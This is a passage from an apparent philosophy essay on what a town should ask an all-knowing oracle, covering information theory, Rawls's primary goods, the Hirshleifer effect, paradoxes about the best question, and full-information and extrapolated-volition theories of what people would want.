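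Strozek adds that, given a second page, he would ask how to harness the sun's power efficiently, and then wonders whether he should ask for that first. He seems to suspect that cheap energy might matter more to him than the obvious discoveries, but he needs some idea of what matters to rank the two requests. Asking for all truths in order of benefit would not remove that need, because the asker would have to say what counts as a benefit.

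### What a summary leaves out

Any request for a short answer has the same problem as Strozek's page, because a description can be shortened only so far without losing something. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that the average number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify a state can't be less than the entropy of the question "Which state is it?" For four equally likely states, that minimum is two answers.

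A page of 3,000 characters, each chosen from 32 symbols, can hold 15,000 yes-or-no answers. Recording whether each of the town's 100 residents will be ill on each day of the next twenty years takes 730,000 such answers. Most people are well on most days, so an efficient code might shrink the record by four-fifths, but it would still fill nearly ten pages.

If a description has to be shorter than the limit, some different states must share a description. Somebody then has to decide which confusions are the least harmful. Information theorists do this with a distortion measure, a function *d*(*x*, *y*) that gives how harmful it is to read *y* when the truth is *x*. The rate-distortion function *R*(*D*) gives the smallest number of bits per state that can keep the average distortion at or below *D*. Theorists can use this mathematics to find the most efficient summary for a given measure, but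 not to choose the measure.

The farmers and shopkeepers would use different measures. If a mistake about the flood counts as 1 and a mistake about growth counts as 0, the answer to "Will it flood?" is a perfect one-bit summary. If only growth matters, that answer is useless. If both mistakes count as 1, each of the first three questions in the table is as good as any single yes-or-no question can be, and leaves half a mistake on average.

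The oracle can reduce this loss by coding its answers for many towns together. Suppose it is summarising the futures of a great many independent towns like this one, and may use one bit per town. It could bring the error rate down to about 11% each for floods and growth, or 0.22 mistakes per town instead of 0.5. But that code treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, and a town full of farmers would want a different code because one kind matters more to them.

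Everyday compression involves the same choice. Some audio formats save space by discarding sounds that listeners would hardly notice. This suits people who want music but could ruin a recording for a biologist studying insect calls. Ordinary written summaries also discard information, but their writers rarely say how they decided what to leave out.

The residents do not need to agree on a measure for private decisions. Each can ask for a separate page that leaves out whatever matters least to their own plans. For a shared decision, they could read one another's pages, but a hundred pages may be more than anyone will read, and summarizing them would again require a common measure.

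### Means that serve many ends

Another approach is to ask the oracle how to get things that people can use for almost any purpose. Cheap energy could run the clinic's equipment, heat the school and light the park. Residents who disagree about what to build might all agree to ask how to get cheap energy.

John Rawls relied on a similar idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In his thought experiment, people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their wealth, religion or even values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that they can still choose rationally because they know they will need what Rawls calls primary social goods to pursue their purposes, "whatever they may be". These goods are money, rights, freedoms, opportunities, positions of power and the social conditions that let people respect themselves. Kis writes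 in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* that the choosers are assumed to prefer some primary goods to none, and more to less.

Many kinds of knowledge are plausibly useful whatever one's goals. Thomas Hobbes held that nearly everyone needs personal security and an absence of social chaos to live a good life, and few people, whatever their values, would object if the oracle told them how to prevent burglaries. An asker who hasn't chosen a goal seems to be in much the same position as the people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, who don't know what their own goals are.

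In 1973, Adina Schwartz, in *Moral neutrality and primary goods*, and Thomas Nagel objected that Rawls's assumption about primary goods is not neutral because it favours some ways of life. Piper summarises their arguments in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*. Schwartz argued that a preference for more primary goods would help to produce a society based on wanting more wealth, which someone who turned out to be a socialist would find unacceptable. Nagel argued that primary goods are biased towards individualism and against ideals that depend on how people live together. People who chose behind the veil might find that they had committed themselves to arrangements that violated their deepest convictions.

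One reply is that nobody has to use a good they don't want. That works for a resident who prefers candles, but less well for a group whose way of life depends on other people. Suppose ten families in the town share one kitchen and cut firewood together because they believe people should depend on their neighbours, which is the sort of ideal Nagel had in mind. When power becomes cheap, half of them buy their own stoves. The other five families can still refuse the power, but they can't bring back the kitchen all ten had shared.

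Piper points out that these objections assume that the people behind the veil will later live in the society they choose and could regret the choice. Rawls could resist this assumption to some extent, since he described them as artificial persons in a thought experiment. The residents are real and will live with the results, so the objections have more force against their request than they may have against Rawls.

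Even people who all want a good may not benefit from it equally. Cheap electricity, for example, would do more for someone with a workshop full of machines than for someone who rents a single room. Lehning (1990), in *Liberalism and Capabilities*, takes neutrality to require that everyone be equally able to pursue their own idea of a good life. He doubts that Rawls's theory secures this and prefers Amartya Sen's approach, which looks at what people can do with the goods they have.

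Asking for cheap energy is still less partisan than asking for a larger clinic. Before asking the oracle how to get it, the residents can ask who would regret the change and why. If the firewood families are the only ones who would regret it, the town can decide whether to go ahead, and perhaps how to compensate them.

### When public knowledge destroys insurance

Knowledge can also make people worse off when everyone learns it at once. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) showed that a community of risk-averse people might pay an outsider who knew the future not to reveal it until they had traded with one another. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, although Jacques Drèze had identified the possibility earlier.

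Suppose Nadia farms the north bank of a river and Karl farms the south. One bank will flood, and the two are equally likely to. The farmer on the dry side will harvest 100 sacks of grain and the other will harvest none. Both value a harvest at the square root of the number of sacks, so each extra sack means less to them than the one before. If they agree in advance to split the grain equally, each is sure of 50 sacks, worth about 7.07. Without the agreement, each has an even chance of a harvest worth 10 or one worth 0, for an average of 5.

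Now the oracle announces which bank will flood before the farmers have signed anything. The farmer on the dry side no longer has a reason to share, so they make no agreement. That farmer is glad afterwards, but before the announcement neither knows who will be lucky, and both would rather not hear it. Getting 25 sacks for sure is also worth 5, so each would give up as many as 25 of their 50 sacks to keep the oracle quiet.

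Blackwell's theorem doesn't rule this out. If only Nadia heard the answer, she could still sign the agreement or refuse it, so she couldn't be worse off. A public announcement changes what Karl is willing to sign, which takes away one of her options.

Hirshleifer notes that the conclusion may change if people can use the information to produce more. Suppose a warning would let the farmer on the threatened bank save some of the crop. Announcing it before the farmers sign then does more good than harm only if it saves more than about 17 sacks. Signing first and asking afterwards is better still. If the warning saves 10 sacks, signing first leaves each farmer with 55, worth about 7.42. The value is 7.07 if nobody warns them and averages 6.58 if the warning comes before they sign.

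The residents can therefore avoid much of the problem by arranging their insurance before they question the oracle, but that may not be possible for facts about their health. Certain mutations in the BRCA1 gene raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. If the oracle publicly named everyone with these mutations, carriers could have extra check-ups, but insurers might, if allowed, charge them more or turn them away. According to *The Two Faces of Information*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, public information helps people protect themselves but limits how far they can share risks, and under some conditions it does more harm than good even when it is free and precise.

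Telling only one person creates a different problem. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, everyone has 100 units of corn now and next year will have either 200 (with probability 0.6) or 80 (with probability 0.4). They can trade claims to next year's corn but can't store any or grow more. Each person's expected utility is 9.54 with or without a public forecast, because nobody can do anything useful with the forecast. Someone who alone knew the outcome could gain, entirely from their neighbours, by selling claims that were about to become worthless. This would raise their own expected utility to 10.21, or to 10.88 if they speculated as well.

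### Discoveries that help people do harm

Knowledge that is useful whatever one's goals is also useful to people with bad goals. Blackwell's theorem covers every decision problem, including a poisoner's choice of poison. A complete account of how the body absorbs chemicals would help doctors treat patients, but it would also help poisoners kill people.

Eli Whitney's cotton gin, patented in 1794, is a historical example. A page of obvious discoveries written in 1790 might well have included it. The gin made cotton much cheaper to clean, but it also made slavery more profitable, because enslaved people grew most of the additional cotton in the American South. Hirshleifer uses the gin to show how an inventor could profit from knowing early how prices would move, and lists the value of slaves among the things it was bound to affect.

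Strozek's request for obvious discoveries may even increase this danger, because some discoveries that take little skill to understand also take little skill to misuse. A weapon that anybody could understand at once and make in a kitchen is more of a threat to the town than one that only a large laboratory could build.

The residents could ask the oracle to leave out any discovery that would cause more deaths than it prevented in the fifty years after they published it. The oracle could apply that rule exactly, but the rule counts only deaths, so it would let through a cheap way to listen to neighbours through their walls. It would also let through a discovery that saved a thousand patients and led to nine hundred murders. Some residents would publish that discovery and others would refuse, even if they all accepted both figures.

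## Asking the oracle which question to ask

Nobody in the town knows that an old mine runs under the site for the school. The residents have no reason to ask about mines, and an oracle that only answers questions won't bring the subject up. They could guard against such gaps by asking the oracle what the best question would be. Philosophers have worked on this idea since 1997, mostly as a puzzle in logic. They have made good progress on the logic, but much less on what "best" means.

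### The angel's reply

The angel in Markosian's story allows the philosophers one question and gives them a day to choose it. Some want to know whether to check a car's oil when the engine is hot or cold, but most think that would waste the question. They would like to ask which question is best and what its answer is, but that looks like two questions. If they ask only which question is best, they will probably never get to ask it. If they ask only for the answer to the best question, the angel might say "seven", which would mean nothing to them.

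At the last minute, a young logician suggests asking for the ordered pair whose first member is the best question they could ask and whose second member is the answer to that question. The angel replies that the pair consists of the question they have just asked and the answer he is now giving, and then he disappears.

Markosian leaves readers to work out what went wrong. Sider (1997), in *On the Paradox of the Question*, argues that the angel broke his promise to tell the truth. He judges a question by how much the human race would benefit from having its answer. If the angel's reply were true, the philosophers would have asked the best question and received its answer. But that answer benefits nobody, so a question about car oil would have been better. The reply is therefore false.

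The argument depends on the word "best". Gavin Wraith, commenting on a blog post by Baez (2016), *The Ultimate Question, and its Answer*, recalls a physics lecturer in the early days of Sussex University who proposed an exam question that required students to propose a question for next year's exam and give a sample answer. The lecturer's own sample answer was "See above." This is circular in the same way as the angel's reply, but it is arguably correct, because the lecturer didn't ask for the best question.

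It is also unclear how much the angel said. Another blog post, Proper Treatment's *Best question* (2008), treats a question as a function that turns a short answer into a full statement. For example, "What did Waldo eat?" turns "tofu" into "Waldo ate tofu". On this reading, the angel's full statement, S, has to be equivalent to "Yours is the best question, and S." Any statement that implies the philosophers asked the best question meets this condition, even a contradiction.

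### Whether any question is best

A more honest angel would also have had trouble. Suppose the logician's question is the best one. Its answer must then be a pair containing that question and the pair itself, which is useless, so the question isn't the best. Now suppose that some other question is the best, such as how to end world hunger. The angel would name that question and answer it, so the philosophers would learn both how to end world hunger and that this was the best thing to ask. The logician's question would then be at least as good as the one about hunger, so the one about hunger couldn't be better than all others.

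*The Paradox of the Question* (Wasserman and Whitcomb 2011) turns this into a contradiction. If learning which question is best has some value of its own, the logician's question is the best one if and only if it isn't. Wasserman and Whitcomb resolve this by arguing that the logician's question presupposes that one question is better than all the others. If that is false, an honest angel would correct the mistake by answering that there is no such pair.

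Sider had tried to avoid the presupposition by asking for *one* of the best questions and its answer. This allows for ties, but it led him to a paradox he could not solve. Suppose his new question is one of the best. It can't be the only one, because its only answer would then be a useless loop like the angel's. So it must tie with ordinary questions, such as the one about hunger. But the loop is still a correct answer, and the angel might give it. The question about hunger doesn't carry that risk, so the new question is worse and isn't one of the best. Suppose instead that it isn't one of the best. Then the angel has to name and answer some other question and can't give the loop. That makes the new question as good as the one the angel names, so it is one of the best.

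Wasserman and Whitcomb suggest two ways out. One is to deny that there are any best questions, perhaps because every question has a better one. Sider had already objected that it was hard to believe reasoning alone could force anyone to accept this. He added that if the philosophers had only fifteen seconds to speak, they could choose from only finitely many English questions. Wasserman and Whitcomb reply that Sider himself used reasoning alone to show that no single question is best. This answers the first objection but not the second, which is stronger because in any finite set of questions, at least one has no better question in the set, unless the comparisons are circular.

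The other response is that every question risks a useless answer. Someone who asks for the solution to world hunger may be told that the solution to world hunger is the solution to world hunger. Sider's question would then be no riskier than any other. This response works if the angel wants to help, since he would avoid both kinds of useless answer, and also if he is malicious, since he would answer any question uselessly. It works less well for an oracle that always speaks plainly but has no preferences. Such an oracle would explain how to end world hunger if asked, but it would have no reason to choose an informative pair over the loop if both were correct.

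A simpler solution is to prevent the question from applying to itself. Mike Shulman, another commenter on Baez's post, compares the puzzle to Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest whole number that nobody can name in under twenty words", a phrase that seems to name that number in twelve. The residents can avoid the loop by asking for one of the best questions that don't mention questions or answers. Since they can question the oracle more than once, they can ask which question to ask next and then ask it, instead of requesting a pair.

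### Asking for truths instead

Sider would have asked the angel for a truth instead of a question, namely the truth that the philosophers would benefit most from hearing, or one such truth if several tied. The angel couldn't just say "seven", because a number on its own wouldn't benefit the philosophers.

Wasserman and Whitcomb describe a 1999 proposal by Alexander Scott and Michael Scott to give every possible English question a code number and ask the oracle for all the answers in numerical order. The oracle would say "rhubarb" for any number that doesn't belong to an answerable question. The request contains no value words, so the oracle could start at once. It would presumably say "rhubarb" to "Which project is best for the town?" But if it had to finish each answer before starting the next, it would get stuck at the first question with an endless answer, such as "What are the prime numbers?",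 and might never reach the questions about the mine.

Varzi (2001), in *The Best Question*, also wants more than one truth, but points out that infinitely many truths are silly and useless. An angel who listed those first would never reach a worthwhile truth in the philosophers' lifetimes. Varzi therefore limits the list to truths that people can state in a certain number of words from a fixed vocabulary, which makes the list finite.

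A finite list of truths can still be far too long to read out. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ strings of ten words. If only one in a trillion of these stated a truth, an angel who read out one truth a second would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Varzi is willing to let the philosophers' descendants continue taking notes, but he sees that the philosophers could have no descendants if the angel reads the truths in the wrong order. People may need to learn a particular truth within a year to avoid accidentally blowing up the planet.

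Varzi therefore puts one truth before another if people would benefit more from learning it first. If a certain diet made people live longer, the angel would mention this early, and the philosophers would live to hear more of the list. In later versions, Varzi leaves out truths that are logically equivalent to earlier ones, and pairs each truth with a question it answers so that people can look things up. The list can't contain his own request paired with the angel's answer, because that answer would exceed the word limit.

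### Ties, length and the alphabet

Varzi accepts that benefit may not rank every pair of truths. Where it doesn't, he puts the shorter truth first, and if both have the same length, he goes by alphabetical order. He says that this puts all the truths into a single sequence, but it can fail to do so. Suppose the residents could learn three things:

- Honey eases winter coughs.
- Reading aloud daily helps slow readers.
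- Moving the well uphill would end the summer fevers.

They agree that learning about the well would be more beneficial than learning about the honey, but they can't rank either against the advice on reading. Under Varzi's rule, the well comes before the honey because it is more beneficial. The honey comes before the reading because it takes four words instead of six, and the reading comes before the well because it takes six instead of nine. Each truth has another ahead of it, so none can go first. Condorcet found the same kind of cycle in majority voting.

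An easy fix is for the oracle to consider, at each step, only the truths that no remaining truth beats on benefit, and to choose the shortest of those. It would then give the advice on reading first, followed by the truths about the well and the honey.

The oracle can follow this rule without making a value judgement, but only because the rule is arbitrary. A resident with a fever could fairly ask why they have to wait until the town has heard about reading, and the only answer would be that the sentence about the well is three words longer. Alphabetical order is just as arbitrary. "Park" comes before "school" in English, but "parc" comes after "école" in French, so the town might hear about a different project first if it spoke French. Defending short sentences because they save time would be a value judgement, since it treats the time saved as a good enough reason to make the other truth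 wait. Drawing lots seems fairer because it gives each truth an equal chance, but choosing it for that reason would also rely on a value.

An arbitrary tie-break does little harm when two truths are equally beneficial, because nobody loses much by hearing either one first. But two truths can also go unranked because people disagree strongly about which matters more. With 100 residents, the unanimity ranking would probably leave most pairs of truths unranked. If the oracle used that ranking to decide which truths to give first, sentence length and the alphabet would determine most of the order.

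### True replies that help nobody

Even a perfectly ordered list is useless if the angel refers to it without saying what is on it. Wasserman and Whitcomb note that someone who asks for the author of *Huckleberry Finn* could truthfully hear "Mark Twain", "my favourite author" or "the author of *Huckleberry Finn*". If the angel had privately named Twain "Al", he could say "Al". Baez suggests a crueller reply to Sider's request, in which the angel says that the most beneficial truth is the one the philosophers will all learn on a certain date, "two days after it is too late."

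Sider foresaw the problem and suggested requiring the answer in some standard form. Varzi considers this and also considers trusting the angel to follow the ordinary norms of conversation. But he worries that the angel could start reading the list aloud and never finish the first item, by taking longer over each successive part. He ends by asking the angel what the list would sound like if he read it aloud himself.

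According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician Lennart Åqvist proposed that asking a question means commanding the hearer to make the asker know the answer. On that view, an angel who said "Al" would be disobeying the command. Wasserman and Whitcomb disagree. They think a person can answer a question without removing anyone's ignorance, as when someone answers a question from God.

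Their own solution is to word the question so that an unhelpful reply would be false. They define a maximally beneficial experience as one of the most beneficial that the angel could give them by telling them something. Then they ask him for something such that his telling them something about it would give them an experience of that kind.

Suppose the angel has privately named some such thing "Darrel" and replies "Darrel." He is claiming that if he told them something about Darrel, they would have a maximally beneficial experience. But he has just told them something about Darrel, and it did them no good. On the standard theory of conditionals, an "if" statement is false when its first part is true and its second part is false. His claim is therefore false, and an honest angel can't make it.

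The angel could still reply, truthfully but unhelpfully, that no experience is maximally beneficial, if he could always give them a more beneficial one. Wasserman and Whitcomb therefore add a fallback request for an experience that is more than "very very … very beneficial", where the number of "verys" is the factorial of the largest number anyone has ever referred to. If the angel can't provide that, they ask for as many "verys" as he can manage.

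A larger number would always make the question better, so they conclude that there seems to be no best question. They aren't sure whether this makes every question wrong to ask, or whether a question with a large enough number is good enough. Their conclusion also requires unlimited time to speak. In Sider's fifteen seconds, the philosophers could specify only finitely many numbers, so there would be a largest one.

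### The missing standard

A more basic difficulty with most of these requests is that an oracle without opinions needs to know what counts as better or as a benefit.

| Request | Whose benefit counts |
|---|---|
| Markosian's logician: the best question and its answer | Not stated |
| Sider: the most beneficial truth | The human race |
| Scott and Scott: all answers, in order of code number | Nobody's |
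| Varzi: many truths, the most beneficial first | The philosophers, their children and later generations |
| Wasserman and Whitcomb: something that it would be maximally beneficial to hear about | The philosophers |

Scott and Scott don't need a standard of benefit, but someone has to choose the code that assigns numbers to questions. A resident who wanted the clinic could give the lowest numbers to questions about its advantages.

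Sider stipulates who should benefit, but not what benefits them or how to compare benefits. One truth might save a thousand lives, while another would cure a million people of back pain. The oracle could predict both results exactly and still not know which truth would benefit the human race more. Wasserman and Whitcomb observe in a footnote that the quality of a question presumably depends on the questioner's interests, then stipulate that knowing which question is best is in the philosophers' interests. That is reasonable in a logic puzzle, but the residents can't settle what is good for them by stipulation.

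The decision theorists' formula for the value of a question can identify the best question for one person with known preferences and a decision to make. But when a farmer and a shopkeeper ask which question is best "for us", the oracle still needs a way to weigh their preferences against each other.

Cleverer wording can't fill this gap. In Wasserman and Whitcomb's version, the angel can't reply "Darrel" because it is false that hearing about Darrel is maximally beneficial. If nobody has defined "beneficial", that claim may be neither true nor false, and a ban on false replies won't rule out the answer "Darrel". At most, the oracle could truthfully point out that the word needs a definition.

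The residents therefore need to distinguish a badly worded answer from one that depends on an undefined standard. Suppose they ask for the most useful fact they don't know, and the oracle replies, "The one written on page 212 of the county survey." If they then ask for the same fact in words everyone in town understands, and the oracle tells them that an old mine runs under the site for the school, the only problem with the first answer was its wording.

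An undefined standard can be harder to notice. The oracle would ask what the residents meant by "useful", but a less careful answerer might silently choose a meaning and tell them about the mine. That reply would be clear, true and worth knowing, but the residents couldn't tell from it that another meaning of "useful" would have led to the fact about the well. They could find out by asking which fact comes first if "useful" means saving lives, saving money or improving the school. If the answer changes, they have to choose a meaning or hear more than one fact.

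### Naming a standard

The obvious fix is to state the standard in the request by asking for the question that is "best by the goals of this group". *Contest*, a 2019 forum post that offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle AI, similarly defined good questions as "safe and useful". That was enough for a competition, because its organiser could judge the doubtful cases. The town has no such judge, so the residents would have to define their standard in more detail.

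They would have to decide who belongs to the group and whether its goals are the ones people state or the ones they act on. They would also need a rule for combining goals that conflict. If they wrote the goals down, they would probably leave some out, as in the request that led to the traffic ban. One commenter in *poll ask anything to an all knowing demon edition* would replace "better" with the verdict they would reach after questioning a second oracle, which makes the standard depend on what people would think later.

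A narrower request needs less agreement. The residents could ask, "Which fact that none of us knows would change the most people's first choice among the clinic, the school and the park?" This is a descriptive question, and the answer might well be the mine. But it selects facts only by how many people's choices they would change, and a scandal about the architect's marriage might change more than the mine would.

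They could instead ask the oracle to tell each resident the one fact that would most help that person pick a project by their own preferences. The residents wouldn't need a common goal, and a hundred sentences are short enough for everyone to read. Ana might hear about the mine because she worries about her daughter's safety, and a childless neighbour might hear about it because he worries about the cost of filling it in. The townspeople would then know about the mine even though the two disagree about why it matters.

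## Asking what people would want after reflection

The oracle knows that Ben would switch from the clinic to the park if he learned that the clinic won't have a dentist. It can work this out without telling him anything, and it could do the same for everyone in town. So instead of asking "What should we do?", the residents might ask, "What would we choose if we knew more and thought about it for longer?" The oracle would then predict each person's reflective preference, meaning what they would prefer after learning or thinking more under stated conditions. The question passes the test for descriptive wording once the residents specify what they would learn and how long they would think.

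The forum commenter who would defer to a second oracle used the same method. The commenter wanted to know whether it would be better to hear from an infallible oracle that they were making no major mistakes, or that they were making a major mistake the oracle didn't name. In case "better" by their own preferences was too vague, they offered a substitute question: would they conclude that the first outcome was better after asking another infallible oracle any number of questions? The substitute still uses the word "better", but its answer depends on whether the commenter would reach that conclusion.

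The second oracle has no opinions either, so the imagined commenter still has to weigh what it tells them. The real commenter saves time, because the first oracle can immediately report the outcome of a conversation that might take years. But the wording doesn't specify which questions the imagined commenter would ask, in what order, or when they would stop, and each of these could affect the conclusion.

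### Full-information theories

Some philosophers have used similar predictions to define what is good for a person. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post by Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88, traces the idea back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. Richard Brandt gave a detailed version in 1979. He proposed testing desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly imagines the relevant facts, and he called a desire rational if it survived. Ben's desire for the clinic would presumably not survive.

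Asking what a fully informed person would want can give the wrong answer. In an example from Muehlhauser and crazy88, someone wants to see a film, so they have a reason to look up when it starts. A fully informed version of that person already knows the time and so doesn't want to look it up. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by making the informed self an adviser. He held that a person's good is what they would want their present self to want if they had full and vivid information about their situation and made no errors of reasoning. On this account, the informed filmgoer would want their present self to look up the time.

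Loeb (1995) says in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that these theories are attractive partly because they make a person's good depend on something in that person, which would help to explain why people usually care about their own good.

David Enoch, quoted in a comment on the forum post *Against utilitarianism*, questions why anyone would consult the informed self. People keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a weak battery would do no harm. Similarly, if a person's wishes make things good for them, rather than tracking some independent fact about what is good, it is unclear why informed wishes should count for more than ignorant ones. Ben's case suggests a partial answer. He wants a dentist, and information helps him see that the clinic won't provide one, so his reason to consult his informed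 self comes from a goal he already has. This answer doesn't cover cases where learning changes the goals themselves.

### The order in which people learn

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach is unworkable. One of his premises is that living one kind of life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. If so, the order in which someone gathers information may affect what they conclude.

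Ordinary facts could have the same effect. Suppose a resident called Vera hears five facts about the town. One clearly favours the clinic and one clearly favours the school. The other three describe problems that either project would ease, and Vera counts each towards whichever project is already ahead. The table gives her running score, with the clinic's points first.

| Fact | Score, hearing the facts from the top down | Score, hearing them from the bottom up |
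|---|---|---|
| The nearest doctor is an hour away. | 1–0 | 1–4 |
| Asthma keeps eight children at home. The clinic would treat them, and the school would send a tutor. | 2–0 | 0–4 |
| Some patients misread their medicine labels. The clinic would have a nurse to explain them, and the school would teach adults to read. | 3–0 | 0–3 |
| Young mothers leave school early. The clinic would have a midwife, and the school would have a nursery. | 4–0 | 0–2 |
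| One in five ten-year-olds can't read. | 4–1 | 0–1 |

Vera supports the clinic by 4 to 1 if she starts at the top and the school by 4 to 1 if she starts at the bottom. Hearing everything again wouldn't change her mind, because she would sort the shared problems as she did before. Each version of Vera could learn about the other and conclude that the other had missed what mattered.

The oracle could check all 120 orders. Suppose Vera sets a shared problem aside while the score is level and counts it as soon as one project leads. Then the clinic ends ahead in 54 orders and the school in 54. In the other 12, she hears the two clear facts first, reaches 1–1 and never decides. So asking what most of the possible Veras would choose gives no answer.

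A more careful Vera would count each shared problem against both projects and reach 4–4 in any order. That would remove the bias, but she still wouldn't know which to build. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* accepts this sort of result. The commenter thinks two lives may be incomparable if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one and some recommend the other, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. This may well be true of Vera's choice, but the town still has to decide what to do with its money.

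### Lives that don't fit in one mind

Sobel also thinks that people can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them. Shemmer (2011) explains the difficulty in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*: a fully informed person would have to know how an event feels to people with very different lives. To compare these experiences, the fully informed person would need to take up conflicting points of view at once, but taking up one excludes the other.

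The philosopher Connie Rosati raised the same objection. Rosati (1995) describes full-information theories as trying to lift people out of their own limited perspectives into a bird's-eye view. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Norlin 1995), a review of Rosati's article of the same name, illustrates the problem with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. A person normally has to be sensitive to appreciate the first and insensitive to appreciate the second. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that they would have no settled personality with which to prefer either. Norlin fairly adds that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

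Sobel considered an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. He objected that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, and that the process might drive the adviser mad. Giving the adviser a stronger mind may not help. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel as saying that the limitations these theories remove play a fundamental part in how people come to value things.

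In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky denies that the best judge of a life is always someone who has led it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, and he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. Few people would disagree about heroin, but his reply requires someone to decide which experiences teach people what is valuable and which distort their judgement. Becoming a parent also changes what people want, and a childless resident might reasonably wonder whether it teaches them or distorts their judgement.

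Gwern, who reconstructs Sobel's argument in *Against utilitarianism*, offers a more general defence. Sobel's argument assumes that the adviser must never be wrong, and it fails if occasional mistakes are allowed. Muehlhauser and crazy88 similarly distinguish a definition of a person's good, which has to be right in every case, from a method of discovering it, which only has to be accurate enough. The residents need only a method. They would be satisfied if a month of learning made them less likely to regret their choice, and Sobel's objections don't show that it wouldn't.

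### Advice from a stranger

The more a person learns, the less they may resemble their present self. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer who, once informed, would discover the joy of proving theorems. His informed self would want to tackle a hard mathematical problem, but that desire has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well.

Railton would ask what the mathematician wants for the labourer. Shemmer replies that the mathematician then needs some standard for adapting his own wishes to another person's life. If he wants leisure for himself and hard work for the labourer, he may have a perverse desire to see the labourer suffer. Requiring him to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's good, which is what the theory was supposed to define. This problem is serious for a definition but less so for the residents, who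 can ask the oracle why Ana's informed self gives its advice, so Ana can ignore the advice if the reason is contempt.

Even good advice may fail to motivate the person who receives it. Norlin compares this to someone who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants them to. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting people's ideals among their present motives. A resident who wishes he were more patient would then have a reason to listen to a more patient version of himself. This answer helps less in one of Shemmer's cases, in which the informed self converts to a religion that is consistent with the facts but not required by them. A resident who has no wish to be religious can accept all those facts and still not attend worship.

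Sobel suggests that an informed self used to a nearly perfect existence might think its ordinary counterpart would be better off dead. Yudkowsky suspects that this comes from judging outcomes as gains or losses from one's own position, since people typically feel a loss 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. An adviser who didn't judge that way would see improvements in the ordinary person's life as gains. That seems right, but such an adviser would be even less like the person being advised.

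Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, avoids much of this trouble by idealising less. He defends theories based on informed preferences, which people can form from accurate information and considered judgement, and he allows the amount of information required to vary with the person and the choice. He rejects as untenable theories based on ideal preferences, which are those a person would have with complete information and unlimited mental abilities.

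This suits the town, whose residents could ask, "Which project would each adult choose after a week of asking the oracle anything they liked?" Hardly anyone would change beyond recognition in a week. But somebody has to choose a week rather than a month. Fumagalli cites critics who call the idea of complete information "inescapably normative", and the same could be said of "enough information".

### Reflection by all of humanity

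In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky asked what humanity as a whole would want after reflection. He used a person's "volition" to mean what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the person they wish they were, and had developed further alongside other people. He proposed that the first superintelligent AI should start from the wishes that people extrapolated in this way would share.

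One of Yudkowsky's examples goes well beyond correcting a factual mistake. Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. His real motive is hatred, although he believes hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided on it.

Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, and Vera's 54–54 split is an extreme case. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

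Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might block a slight, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, that is a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them. Later in the same essay, he worried that such rules might make the system too hard to change and decided that they might not belong in its first version.

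The first version of the AI matters mainly because its task is to find out what people would want to replace it with. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes this as overlaying the possible reflective equilibria of the whole species and letting the AI replace its own code with whatever has the most coherent support. A person is in reflective equilibrium when their general principles and particular judgements fit together.

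Bostrom calls this kind of strategy indirect normativity. Designers specify how to find goals and leave the goals themselves open. Coherent extrapolated volition is one example. Another would be an instruction to do whatever is morally right, though it makes sense only if there are moral facts. Yudkowsky explains in his comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* that a list of wishes may omit something people care about, whereas a system that learns values from people might include it.

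### What the designer still has to choose

Yudkowsky concedes, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Anyone who uses indirect normativity has to choose which process to trust, and a process based on reflection requires at least three more choices.

| Choice | Coherent extrapolated volition | The town |
|---|---|---|
| Whose reflection counts | Everyone alive at the start, who may then decide to include others, such as chimpanzees | The adults, all the residents, or people in the next village too |
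| How far to idealise | More knowledge, faster thought, closeness to one's ideals and further development together | A week of questions, a year of experience, or a change of character |
| What to do if people don't converge | Leave options open, and stop or call a programmer if the result is too chaotic | Vote, draw lots or build nothing |

The case of infants shows how much depends on the first two choices. Yudkowsky notes that a six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an adult, so extrapolating from that mind alone might produce a very clever infant. He expects that most people would, after extrapolation, want babies to grow up in the usual way, and he would let those wishes prevail. He admits that a future civilisation might think him a bastard.

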